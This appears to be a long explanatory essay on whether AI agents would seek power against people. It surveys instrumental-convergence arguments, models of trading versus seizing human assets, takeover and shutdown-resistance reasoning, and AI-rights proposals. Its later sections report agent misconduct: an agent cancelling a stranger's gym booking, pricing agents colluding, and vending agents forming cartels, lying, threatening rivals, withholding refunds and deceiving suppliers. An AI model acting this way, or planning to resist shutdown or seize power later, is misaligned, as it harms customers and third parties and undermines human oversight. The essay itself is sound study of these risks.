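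An AI could be predatory on a much smaller scale than Carlsmith's argument describes. An agent that quietly took customers' money to pay for its own computing would be seeking power at their expense, even if it took far less than $1 trillion and people stayed in charge of the world. Someone could therefore reject Carlsmith's last two premises and still expect some agents to work against people.

Carlsmith also distinguishes this danger from an ordinary industrial accident. An agent that needed power to reach its goal would have a reason to spread and to avoid the people trying to contain it, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to do either.

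### Goals that developers choose

Critics object that an AI system's goals won't be chosen at random. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with observing that human intentions, training methods and technical limits will constrain those goals. The risk depends on whether power would help with the goals that future systems actually have, which may be unlike most possible goals.

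The small case can show how much difference training might make. Suppose the other outcomes still have random values between 0 and 1, but developers have trained the agent to put a fixed, high value on letting people switch it off. The table gives the chance that staying on is still best.

| Value of accepting the switch-off | 3 other outcomes | 30 other outcomes | 1,000 other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
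| Random | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 1 (nothing can outweigh it) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that strongly prefers to accept being switched off will nearly always do so when it has only three alternatives. When it has a thousand, it almost always values one of them more, so it will reliably accept only if its limit against resisting is one that nothing can outweigh. Real goals are not random, even about the other outcomes, so the percentages are not literal estimates. But they suggest that a limit the agent merely weighs against other gains will give way more often as the agent becomes able to do more.

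In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random, and finds that even then Bostrom gets little support. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, because every set of desires that favours one action has a mirror-image set that favours the other. Her desires can also concern what she does on the way to an outcome. If she most wants to calculate the digits of pi, she might rather keep calculating than stop to conquer humanity.

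Gallow does find that Sia has three biases, towards actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve her present desires, and actions that give her more choices later. The last bias explains the three-in-four result. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

He uses Russian roulette to show that keeping choices open is different from staying alive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, if Sia commits to a plan in advance, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most available plans begin with playing.

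Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. He also points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few try to make that much because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. He concludes that instrumental convergence is "mostly false".

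The billionaire example exposes a gap, since Omohundro and Bostrom show mainly that resources would be useful. Defenders answer that a superintelligence could get them without giving up much that it wants. Gallow replies that this depends on what Sia wants, which nobody knows. That is a fair reply about Sia, but people would know a good deal about the costs facing an agent whose job is to make a shop profitable. If renting another server costs a few dollars and brings in more, the agent has a reason to rent it. As Bales and colleagues note, Gallow's negative results also assume random desires, so we can learn little from them about trained systems.

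Other philosophers dispute even the parts of the thesis that Gallow accepts. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that two leading accounts of what it means to promote a goal both fail to support the dangerous version of Bostrom's thesis.

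### Loose goals and small errors

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful AI systems would pursue goals hard enough for these arguments to apply. Like Soares and Yudkowsky, she treats goal pursuit as a matter of degree. The most extreme machine on her scale would upgrade your house, buy research and build a vast mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. A robot could instead tidy a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, without ever looking for new ways to tidy. Businesses might prefer systems like this, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

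Omohundro, by contrast, thinks AI systems face pressure to become more consistent. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving from one city to the next, and an opponent can exploit this inconsistency to take their money. He expects a self-modifying AI system to remove such weaknesses until it acts like a consistent maximiser of some goal. Grace agrees that this pressure exists but says it may be too weak to matter. She adds that an agent might fix one inconsistency without becoming more consistent overall.

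Her robot works well as long as its designers can foresee the situations it will meet. Companies want agents largely for jobs where designers can't foresee them, and Soares's argument about long tasks suggests that persistence would help in those jobs. Bales and colleagues add that developers may deliberately give agents goals.

Grace also argues that a slightly wrong goal need not be disastrous. People's values differ too, and if an AI system's values were no further from yours than other people's are, a future it shaped should be no worse for you than one they shaped. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image models trained on many photographs almost never do. A system trained on many examples of human values might likewise capture everything important.

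The comparison leaves out a difference between drawing and acting. An image model produces typical faces, whereas an agent may look for whatever action scores highest by the standard it has learned. That can lead it to unusual actions, where the standard is most likely to be wrong. The boat that went in circles to collect points is an example. Grace herself makes an exception for a system that pretends to share its developers' values until it is free to act, because its real goal could be almost anything.

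### Failures with no steady aim

In January 2026, the critics gained some experimental support from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions. It tested whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. The researchers usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the consistent part, like the error of an archer who always hits left of the target. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 if every error is consistent to 1 if none is.

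The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed problems in real software, and answered questions about AI safety. Across these tasks, their errors were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When Sonnet 4 was asked the same question about its own disconnection repeatedly, it gave a different response nearly every time.

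Longer tasks are usually harder, which might explain the result. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each science question and software problem into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about equally successful.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, they learned where the lowest point was faster than they learned to move towards it steadily.

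Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This makes Carlsmith's fourth premise less likely to be true, because gaining power usually takes many steps toward the same goal. But the models they tested date from 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks.

The study also used tasks with clear targets, where the researchers saw no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, that flaw would become the main source of error as models improve and their other errors shrink. A sales agent that earned its reward by misleading customers would do so more reliably as it improved.

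Correcting random mistakes could have a similar effect. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If an error is half bias and half variance, averaging 32 answers removes nearly all the variance, leaving an error that is about 97% bias. An agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending an email, but developers can make it check its work and try again before it acts. That should make the agent more reliable, including at pursuing a wrong aim if it had one.

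### When the drive starts with the owner

In *Instrumental succession* (August 2026), Estep accepts the critics' view that today's language models have no final goal of their own. He writes that they contain users' goals "as a river contains water". But he finds that the people and companies that control the models have almost all the drives Omohundro and Bostrom described. They protect their models from attack and unauthorised access, stop rivals from copying them, improve their abilities, and acquire the money, chips and electricity to run them. They have commercial reasons to do all this, whatever the models are like inside.

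Estep argues that these habits will pass to AI systems as people delegate more to them. He compares this to a car whose automatic system learns from a human driver and takes over bit by bit, until the steering wheel no longer does anything. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The remaining engineers mostly direct and review the work.

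The description of what companies do is hard to dispute. It also shows how an agent could work against people without any drives of its own. If a company or a state tells an agent to protect its systems and get ahead of its rivals, the agent has the same reason as its owner to acquire resources and resist interference. Estep therefore wants regulation to cover the behaviour of companies and states as well as AI systems.

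His prediction that the drives will move into the AI is much less well supported. The coding figures show that Anthropic has delegated a great deal of work, but not that it has delegated the choice of goals. He also suggests that merging the major AI systems into one coordinated architecture might be the most rational way to end destructive competition. This is risky because it would remove the rival systems that could help people resist the merged one if it went wrong.

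### How far the argument reaches

Omohundro never presented his chess robot as proof that disaster was certain. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls expecting people to respond by working out how to design safe systems, but some audience members stood up red in the face and shouted at him. Designing safe systems, the response he had hoped for, suits the argument because whether a goal leads to conflict with people depends on how the agent pursues it and what limits it accepts.

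The shopkeeper's agent has a job that never ends, so there is always more profit to lose if someone interferes. If developers have trained it only to raise profits, it may hide a bad month from an owner who would otherwise replace it, which would be adversarial even without malice. If they have also trained it to report truthfully and stop when told, even when this lowers profits, it can pursue the same goal without working against its owner. The argument also would not apply to an agent that sorted one batch of invoices and dropped the task as soon as anything got in the way. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect adversarial behaviour only from agents that pursue their goals persistently and have not learned to accept limits.

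## Would a more capable agent take from people or trade with them?

Suppose an agent persistently pursues its own aims and has learned no limits that would restrain it. It might still leave people's property alone, just as an unscrupulous shopkeeper may decide against robbing a regular customer. Its choice would depend on whether taking or trading served its aims better.

### A model of the choice

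As an illustration, suppose people own assets worth 100 to the agent. Trying to seize them would cost it 30, win or lose, and would succeed 60% of the time, so seizing is worth 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30 on average. If the agent trades with people instead, it gains 4 a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10% a year, meaning that 110 next year is worth the same to it as 100 now, trading is worth 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40. The agent does better to trade, but small changes in these numbers can reverse the result.

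| Situation | Value of seizing | Value of trading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 40 | Trade |
| The chance of success rises to 90% | 60 | 40 | Seize |
| Trade brings only 1 a year | 30 | 10 | Seize |
| Trade brings only 1 a year, but conflict costs 55 | 5 | 10 | Trade |
| While it trades, the agent runs a 10% risk each year that someone switches it off | 30 | 18 | Seize |

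Whether a more capable agent keeps peace with people depends on what people can offer and how much the agent would lose in a conflict. People with little to offer can still be safe if the agent would lose enough by attacking them. An agent that expects someone to switch it off has less reason to be patient.

The table compares final choices, but an agent could trade now and seize later. If it expects its chance of success to reach 90% in five years, five years of trade followed by an attack is worth about 52 today, which beats both attacking now and trading forever. Its good behaviour in the meantime would be weak evidence of its plans, and people who suspected this would have a reason to act first.

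### What people could offer

The usual economic argument for continued trade is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or inspect 10 buildings, while a person can write one report or inspect one building. The AI system is better at both, but in the time it takes to inspect a building it could write 10 reports, while the person could write only one. If the AI system pays the person the value of five reports for each inspection, both gain. Salib and Goldstein argue on these grounds in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that people may have something to sell long after AI overtakes them at every valuable task.

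The comparative advantage argument assumes that the AI system's time is scarce. If anyone can run another copy for $2 an hour, and that copy can inspect 10 buildings an hour, nobody will pay a person more than 20 cents per inspection. People might still sell some labour at that price, but they couldn't live on the income. Comparative advantage also shows only that the agent gains something from trade. For peace, it has to gain more from trading than from seizing what people own, and their land and power stations could remain valuable long after their labour had become cheap.

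Pessimists often argue that powerful AI systems wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or checking walls for leaks, and that people couldn't force them to do most of it. She guesses that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day. In her view, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them. Even a deal as simple as "leave the house and you'll find honey in the garden" would benefit both sides. People and AI systems can already communicate with each other, so this obstacle would not apply.

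Grace admits that the comparison with ants is too favourable to people in another way. Ants can do things that humans can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that humans can. Human bodies are the best equipment for very few goals, so an agent that kept people only for their labour would probably replace them in the end. It would first need a way to make its chips and supply its electricity without them.

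Communication also makes threats possible. People understand threats and often give in to them, whereas nobody can frighten a colony of ants into cleaning a pipe.

### Living under the machines' law

People with little to sell would have to live on what they already owned. In a blog post excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees can manage without sharing the locals' values if the locals are "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". Hanson hopes robots will keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves. People could then live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world, though they would not be central to it.

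In the model, Hanson's argument increases what robots would lose from conflict, because confiscating people's savings would weaken the rules that protected the robots' own. This would deter them only if they couldn't write an exception for humans, and human legal systems have often made such exceptions. Colonial courts, for example, enforced contracts between settlers while colonial governments took land from the people who already lived there.

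Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too much. Laws against murder and theft restrain people partly because someone stronger enforces them, and Carlsmith doubts they would restrain AI systems that held most of the hard power. He also objects that training AI systems to fit into the human economy need not give them values like ours.

One of his readers replies that AI systems may not act as a single group. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. An AI system planning a takeover would have to tell others about it, and any of them might expose the plan. Another reader answers that this is reassuring only if many of the AI systems are reliably on people's side. Otherwise, humans might fare much the same even if the AI systems don't act together. Rivalry among AI systems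 makes attacking people riskier only if some of the rivals would gain by defending them.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes conflict more likely. A company owns its AI system and can delete or retrain it at will. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want the replacement. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down. Each side then does best by defeating the other quickly.

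Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side gets 1 more by attacking than by keeping the peace, whatever the other side does. So both attack and each get 1, although each could have had 3.

Salib and Goldstein expect two legal remedies to fail. The first, punishing AI systems for bad behaviour, would deter little because a system that already expects to be deleted has almost nothing to lose. The second is to give AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. People could not credibly promise to honour that right as the systems grew more capable, and anything the systems gained from it would come at people's expense.

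They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. The contracts would be for ordinary exchanges, such as computing power for a cure for a cancer. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because the victim of a breach would not survive to sue. But billions of small deals would make peace more profitable. If trade raises each side's payoff from 3 to 6 when both keep the peace, attacking a peaceful partner, which brings only 4, is the worse choice.

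Attacking would still be the best response to an attack, so each side would also need to trust the other to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think law could help by giving both sides shared expectations about how each will act.

If the agent owned property, it could also be punished. Suppose that in the original model it owns property worth 50 and forfeits it if an attempted seizure fails. At a 60% chance of success, the expected penalty is 20, so the value of seizing falls from 30 to 10. At a 90% chance, the expected penalty is only 5, and seizing is still worth 55. Punishment therefore deters the agent less as it becomes more likely to win, which supports Carlsmith's doubt. Salib and Goldstein accordingly limit their argument to what they call moderately powerful systems, a very wide range around human ability. They accept that a system able to overpower humanity reliably might need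 nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering deception. Trying to keep every unaligned AI system under control gives such systems a reason to hide their aims or escape, and they would have less reason to do so if the law let them pursue those aims openly. Even an AI that wants only paper clips might do better by buying them than by stealing them and risking deactivation.

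Critics of this approach reply that legal freedom doesn't remove the temptation to break the law. Owning property would get the machine more paper clips than owning nothing, but it might get even more by also secretly committing a profitable crime. Human law also depends on most police officers, judges and soldiers caring about prevailing norms even when no one is watching. If all agents obeyed rules only when doing so served their goals, the enforcers would need to be monitored too.

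That objection is strongest against rights that come without other safeguards. Rights could also make a hostile agent richer and so raise its chance of success. Salib and Goldstein consider this danger and judge that, where the rights made any difference, the incentive to keep trading would outweigh it on average. Their model has only two players, humanity and AI, so it better explains why all-out war might not be worthwhile than why one agent would not cheat one customer. A fraudster can trade honestly with thousands of people and still rob a few who are unlikely to notice.

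### Peace without equality

An agent could also take from people without fighting them. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that, because war is costly, rational opponents can usually find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Some of these bargains are extortion. In the model, when trade is worth 10 to the agent and seizing is worth 30, the agent would accept peace if people paid it 20 on top of the trade. If the assets are worth as much to people as to the agent, people would lose 60 on average in an attack, so they would do better to pay, though nothing in the bargain would stop the agent from demanding more later. If its chance of success rose to 90%, it could demand 50.

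Peace can also exist without a bargain. Ethiopian wolves wander among gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. Divers swim away from jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them, and most people never think about plankton. Optimists argue that relations between species, even very unequal ones, usually settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference, and that the same should be true of AI. A more capable AI system could destroy people more easily, but it could also more easily work with them or keep out of their way.

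The examples show that unequal species can live in peace, but counting them cannot show how likely peace with AI is, because the count leaves out species that others wiped out. Indifference can also be deadly, as it was for the frogs in the drained marsh.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks when AI systems' power would leave people with less. He distinguishes power over others, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from power to get things done. A researcher who cures cancer gains the second kind without taking anything from patients, who may become more capable themselves. Instrumental convergence suggests that AI systems would seek power to get things done. Concluding directly from this that people must lose power confuses the two kinds.

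Bales therefore looks at three kinds of loss separately:

- Domination: AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, including getting food, shelter and company.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

Whether any of these happens depends partly on how broad the systems' goals are. Bales thinks it is an open question whether they will have what he calls broadly scoped goals, such as making as much money as possible with no limit on time or method. A system with such a goal would always have a use for more resources.

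Controlling people would be worthwhile only within what he calls a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A system that was too weak could not control them, and a much stronger one might have nothing to gain from their work or to fear from their anger. The stronger system might still want their land and materials, so if its demands were unlimited, people would not be safe just because they were useless and harmless to it.

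Within the zone, Bales thinks an AI system might lose less by trading with people than by using force. People under attack could fight back with AI systems they still controlled, and might find allies among the attacker's rivals. But he cites research on human wars suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make it more likely because each country depends less on any one partner. If AI systems traded mostly with one another, they would likewise lose less by attacking people. Institutions that no longer needed people's work or taxes might also have less reason to look after them.

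A peaceful outcome could still leave people with very little influence. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of Earth's resources and live well, but AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy and people have no say in most of what happens. Bales leaves open how bad that would be. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have unlimited ambitions, but that the arguments for expecting both are speculative.

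### Merging with AI

Trading partners can stop dealing with each other or turn on each other. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers a closer relationship, in which a person and an AI system become parts of one evolving unit. Something similar happened when an ancient microbe began living inside another and became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy in animal and plant cells. The two came to reproduce together, so neither could prosper for long by ruining the other.

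Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that natural selection could act on people and their AI systems as pairs, even if AI were never put into anyone's genes. If every child received a device carrying what the parents' AI systems had learned, children would inherit that learning along with their parents' genes. Pairs that worked well together would then leave more descendants.

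He illustrates the principle with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. The green strain grew faster. Researchers grew mixed communities of the two in 60 small wells, and every 48 hours they used 30 of those communities to start the next 60. When they picked the 30 at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they picked the 30 closest to an even mix, both strains survived, because selecting whole communities protected the slower-growing red strain.

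The slower bacteria survived because the researchers kept choosing mixed communities, and a human–AI partnership would need equally steady pressure. That pressure would be hard to maintain because software changes much faster than human families do. Software can also spread between families, so a version that harmed its first owners could still do well if it moved to new ones quickly enough.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes several routes to such a union, including one in which AI systems that already reproduce by themselves form partnerships with people. He also points out that something produced within a living lineage can come to harm it. The facial cancer of Tasmanian devils began in one animal's cells and now spreads from devil to devil as a parasite.

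Even a successful union might not favour people. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. He thinks businesses could be an early example. If an AI system held a company's routines and knowledge, its owners could copy it to start new companies, and competition would favour the combinations of staff and software that spread best. Such companies would still need people but might hire and keep only those who followed the system's instructions.

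## How could AI systems exploit institutions, and what does scale add?

An agent might be able to use the rules people already obey to get what it wants from them, without fighting or bargaining. Tax offices pay the refunds the law allows and insurers pay valid claims, so anyone who satisfies the wording of a rule in an unexpected way may collect money that nobody meant to give them.

### Obeying a rule and defeating its purpose

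Schneier calls this hacking, a word he uses for much more than computer crime. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, an essay based on his August 2026 conference speech, describes a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted. When England taxed houses by the number of windows, for example, some owners legally reduced their tax by bricking windows up, and the government collected less than it had intended. Schneier treats a tax code as a kind of program, with loopholes as its flaws and accountants as its hackers.

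An AI system could find such flaws because somebody asked it to, or while doing another job. Schneier assumes no evil intent in any of this, and he worries more about the accidental cases because people might never notice them. *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards because it had no rear sensors to register a collision.

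He expects AI to change hacking in four ways:

- Speed: work that takes a person months or years could take hours or seconds.
- Scale: AI systems could exploit a flaw far more often than people could.
- Scope: as people let AI systems make more decisions, about loans or parole for example, a hack of those systems affects more lives.
- Sophistication: an AI system can keep track of more details at once, and so combine rules in more complicated ways.

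Apple and Google once reduced their US taxes with a scheme known as the Double Dutch Irish Sandwich, which combined the laws of three countries with an offshore tax haven. Such schemes are hard for people to find because there are so many combinations to check. A tax code with 1,000 provisions that might interact has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. An adviser who spent an hour on each pair would need almost 300 working years. A thousand AI agents that took one second per group could check every group of three in two days. Nearly all the combinations would be useless, but a few valuable ones would justify the search.

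Rules written for human adversaries often depend on unstated human limits. Schneier points out that people have little time, worry about their reputations and fear punishment. A legislature can tolerate a badly written law for years if only a few specialists can exploit it. He doubts that the US tax authority could cope with dozens of new loopholes at once, let alone thousands. He also expects the powerful to benefit most, because a loophole that saves an ordinary taxpayer a few thousand dollars could be worth billions to an investment bank and its clients.

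So far, the evidence that AI can do this comes mainly from software. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (May 2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Schneier expects AI to be just as good at finding tax loopholes and is confident that big investment banks are already secretly looking for them, but he names no loophole that an AI system has found. Progress may be slower in law because an agent that attacks a program learns within seconds whether the attack worked, whereas a tax scheme may not be tested until an inspector or a judge examines it years later. Schneier wrote in 2021 that AI systems need this kind of quick feedback, along with clearly stated rules and goals, and that ambiguity would protect most human systems for a while.

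### A stranger on a gym waitlist

In Australia in 2026, an AI agent exploited a very small institution, a gym. A man named Andrew had connected OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, to Anthropic's Claude and asked it to book a popular class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew, who was fourth on a waitlist, asked whether the agent could move him to the top, it replied that it had already cancelled the first person's reservation as a test, so he was now third.

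The gym's software checked a user's identity before making a booking or adding someone to a waitlist, but not before cancelling. When Andrew told the agent to undo the change, it couldn't, because the software blocked it from putting someone else back on the list. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back, and nobody appears to have told them. The agent then drafted an email reporting the flaw to the software company, and Andrew approved it.

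Accounts differ on how much Andrew had asked for. The Next Web says the cancellation came before his request, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes it as the agent's response to that request. Either way, the agent got its user a place by taking one from someone who had not agreed to give it up. That fits the definition of predatory behaviour, although nothing suggests the agent aimed to hurt anyone.

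A competent programmer could have found the same flaw, but few would spend an evening looking for it just to move up one place in a gym queue. Small institutions are often safe because attacking them isn't worth the trouble, and AI agents that are cheap to run remove much of that protection.

Legal liability is also hard to assign. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, said that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. The possible defendants he listed were the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the booking system. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, advised users to review what their agents do, particularly where it could affect other people, and told organisations that agents might exploit their weaknesses "at speed and scale" (ASD, 2026).

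### High prices without an agreement

Competition law mainly forbids rivals from agreeing on prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI systems could reach the same result without an agreement, using a simulated market with two competing sellers. For each seller, a separate agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set a price in each of 300 rounds. The agents saw both sellers' past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written to themselves. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them the rival was a computer or suggested cooperating. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

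The sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Under ordinary competition, the price would be about 1.47 and each seller would earn roughly 22 a round. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93 and earn 34 from each. But if one seller stays at 1.93 and the other cuts its price to 1.66, the price-cutter earns 41 and its rival earns 20. If both keep the price at 1.93, customers pay 31% more than under competition.

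Fish and colleagues ran AI pricing agents 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both sets led to prices above the competitive level. Agents instructed to avoid anything that would undermine profitability earned profits close to a monopolist's. Agents reminded that lower prices usually sell more set lower prices. The first group also answered correctly when asked about this, so the reminder changed how the agents set prices without giving them new information.

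The agents seem to have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound earlier runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars. The agents then charged substantially more. An August 2026 update to the study reported that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

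None of this requires hostility towards customers. Fish and colleagues cite research in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills also preferred to keep prices high. Human price-fixers often leave emails or witnesses, but these agents reached similar prices without exchanging messages. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted in the study, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", though a prosecutor would still have to decide what the company had done wrong.

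Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. When the instructions stressed profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% passed the monopoly price. When the instructions mentioned undercutting, the average price was slightly below the competitive price.

Garra then tried three remedies. The first was a warning in the agents' instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second reduced a seller's profits when prices stayed high, without telling the agents why. The third added another seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level. In the table, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

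| Remedy | Instructions stressing profitability | Instructions mentioning undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Extra seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Each figure averages only seven runs, and the last row uses slightly different benchmarks because the extra seller changes the market. Even so, the results suggest that changing what the agents earn works better than telling them to behave. A real regulator would find the penalty harder to apply, because nobody knows the competitive price for most products, whereas Garra could calculate it exactly.

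### Cartels among vending machines

In these pricing experiments, an agent could only set a price. Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives agents more freedom. Each agent gets $500, a simulated vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as it can (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location.

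In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished the solo test with an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In competition, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

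Claude Opus 5 made more money than any model before it but, in Andon Labs' words, "lies, forms illegal cartels, threatens rivals, and refuses to pay refunds". *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) relates this to a change in training. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic had dropped training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels and showed no sign of its predecessors' deception, but it earned less. With Opus 5, both the profits and the misconduct returned, and scammers could not trick it.

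However, a model can also win without cheating customers or suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and quoted real prices to suppliers, and it still beat Claude Opus 4.7, which paid no refunds and invented quotes. GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels.

The cartels were not very stable. In the contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, the agents could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. By September, three newer models did not collude, but Andon Labs found that all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol earned the most of the three, averaging $14,428.

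These tests are weak evidence about what an agent would do unprompted in a real shop, because the customers are simulated and the instructions tell the agents to do whatever it takes to make money. But real owners also judge agents by their profits. An owner who looked only at the final balance would see an unpaid refund as extra income and might keep the agent for that reason.

### What large numbers add

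Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who had just finished training one could use the same machines to run many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated that if the first system able to do almost any intellectual job arrived around 2036, its developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could then earn money to rent more machines.

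More recent figures are larger, but each agent they count may do much less work. Axios wrote in August 2026, without giving a calculation, that billions of agents could soon be acting for people. The figure is plausible, since 700 million weekly users with three agents each would make 2.1 billion. But an agent that books a gym class may run for only a few minutes, while Karnofsky had in mind a skilled worker employed all year.

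Large numbers of AI agents differ from large numbers of people because many of the agents are copies. Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims officers, each with a 1% chance of approving a particular forged claim. A fraudster who sent it to all of them would succeed about ten times. If the insurer replaced them with 1,000 copies of one model that always responded alike, a forgery would work on every copy or on none. After about a hundred different forgeries, the fraudster could expect to find one that worked on all of them. Real copies vary somewhat, but they still share weaknesses. Their similarity also helps the insurer, because one correction can repair every copy.

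Copies can also act together, sometimes by communicating. OpenAI's agents, for example, used a hidden message board to exchange ways of breaking into computers. The pricing agents could keep prices high without messages, because each expected its rival to retaliate against a price cut. But agents can also have reasons to betray one another, as when GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own agreement.

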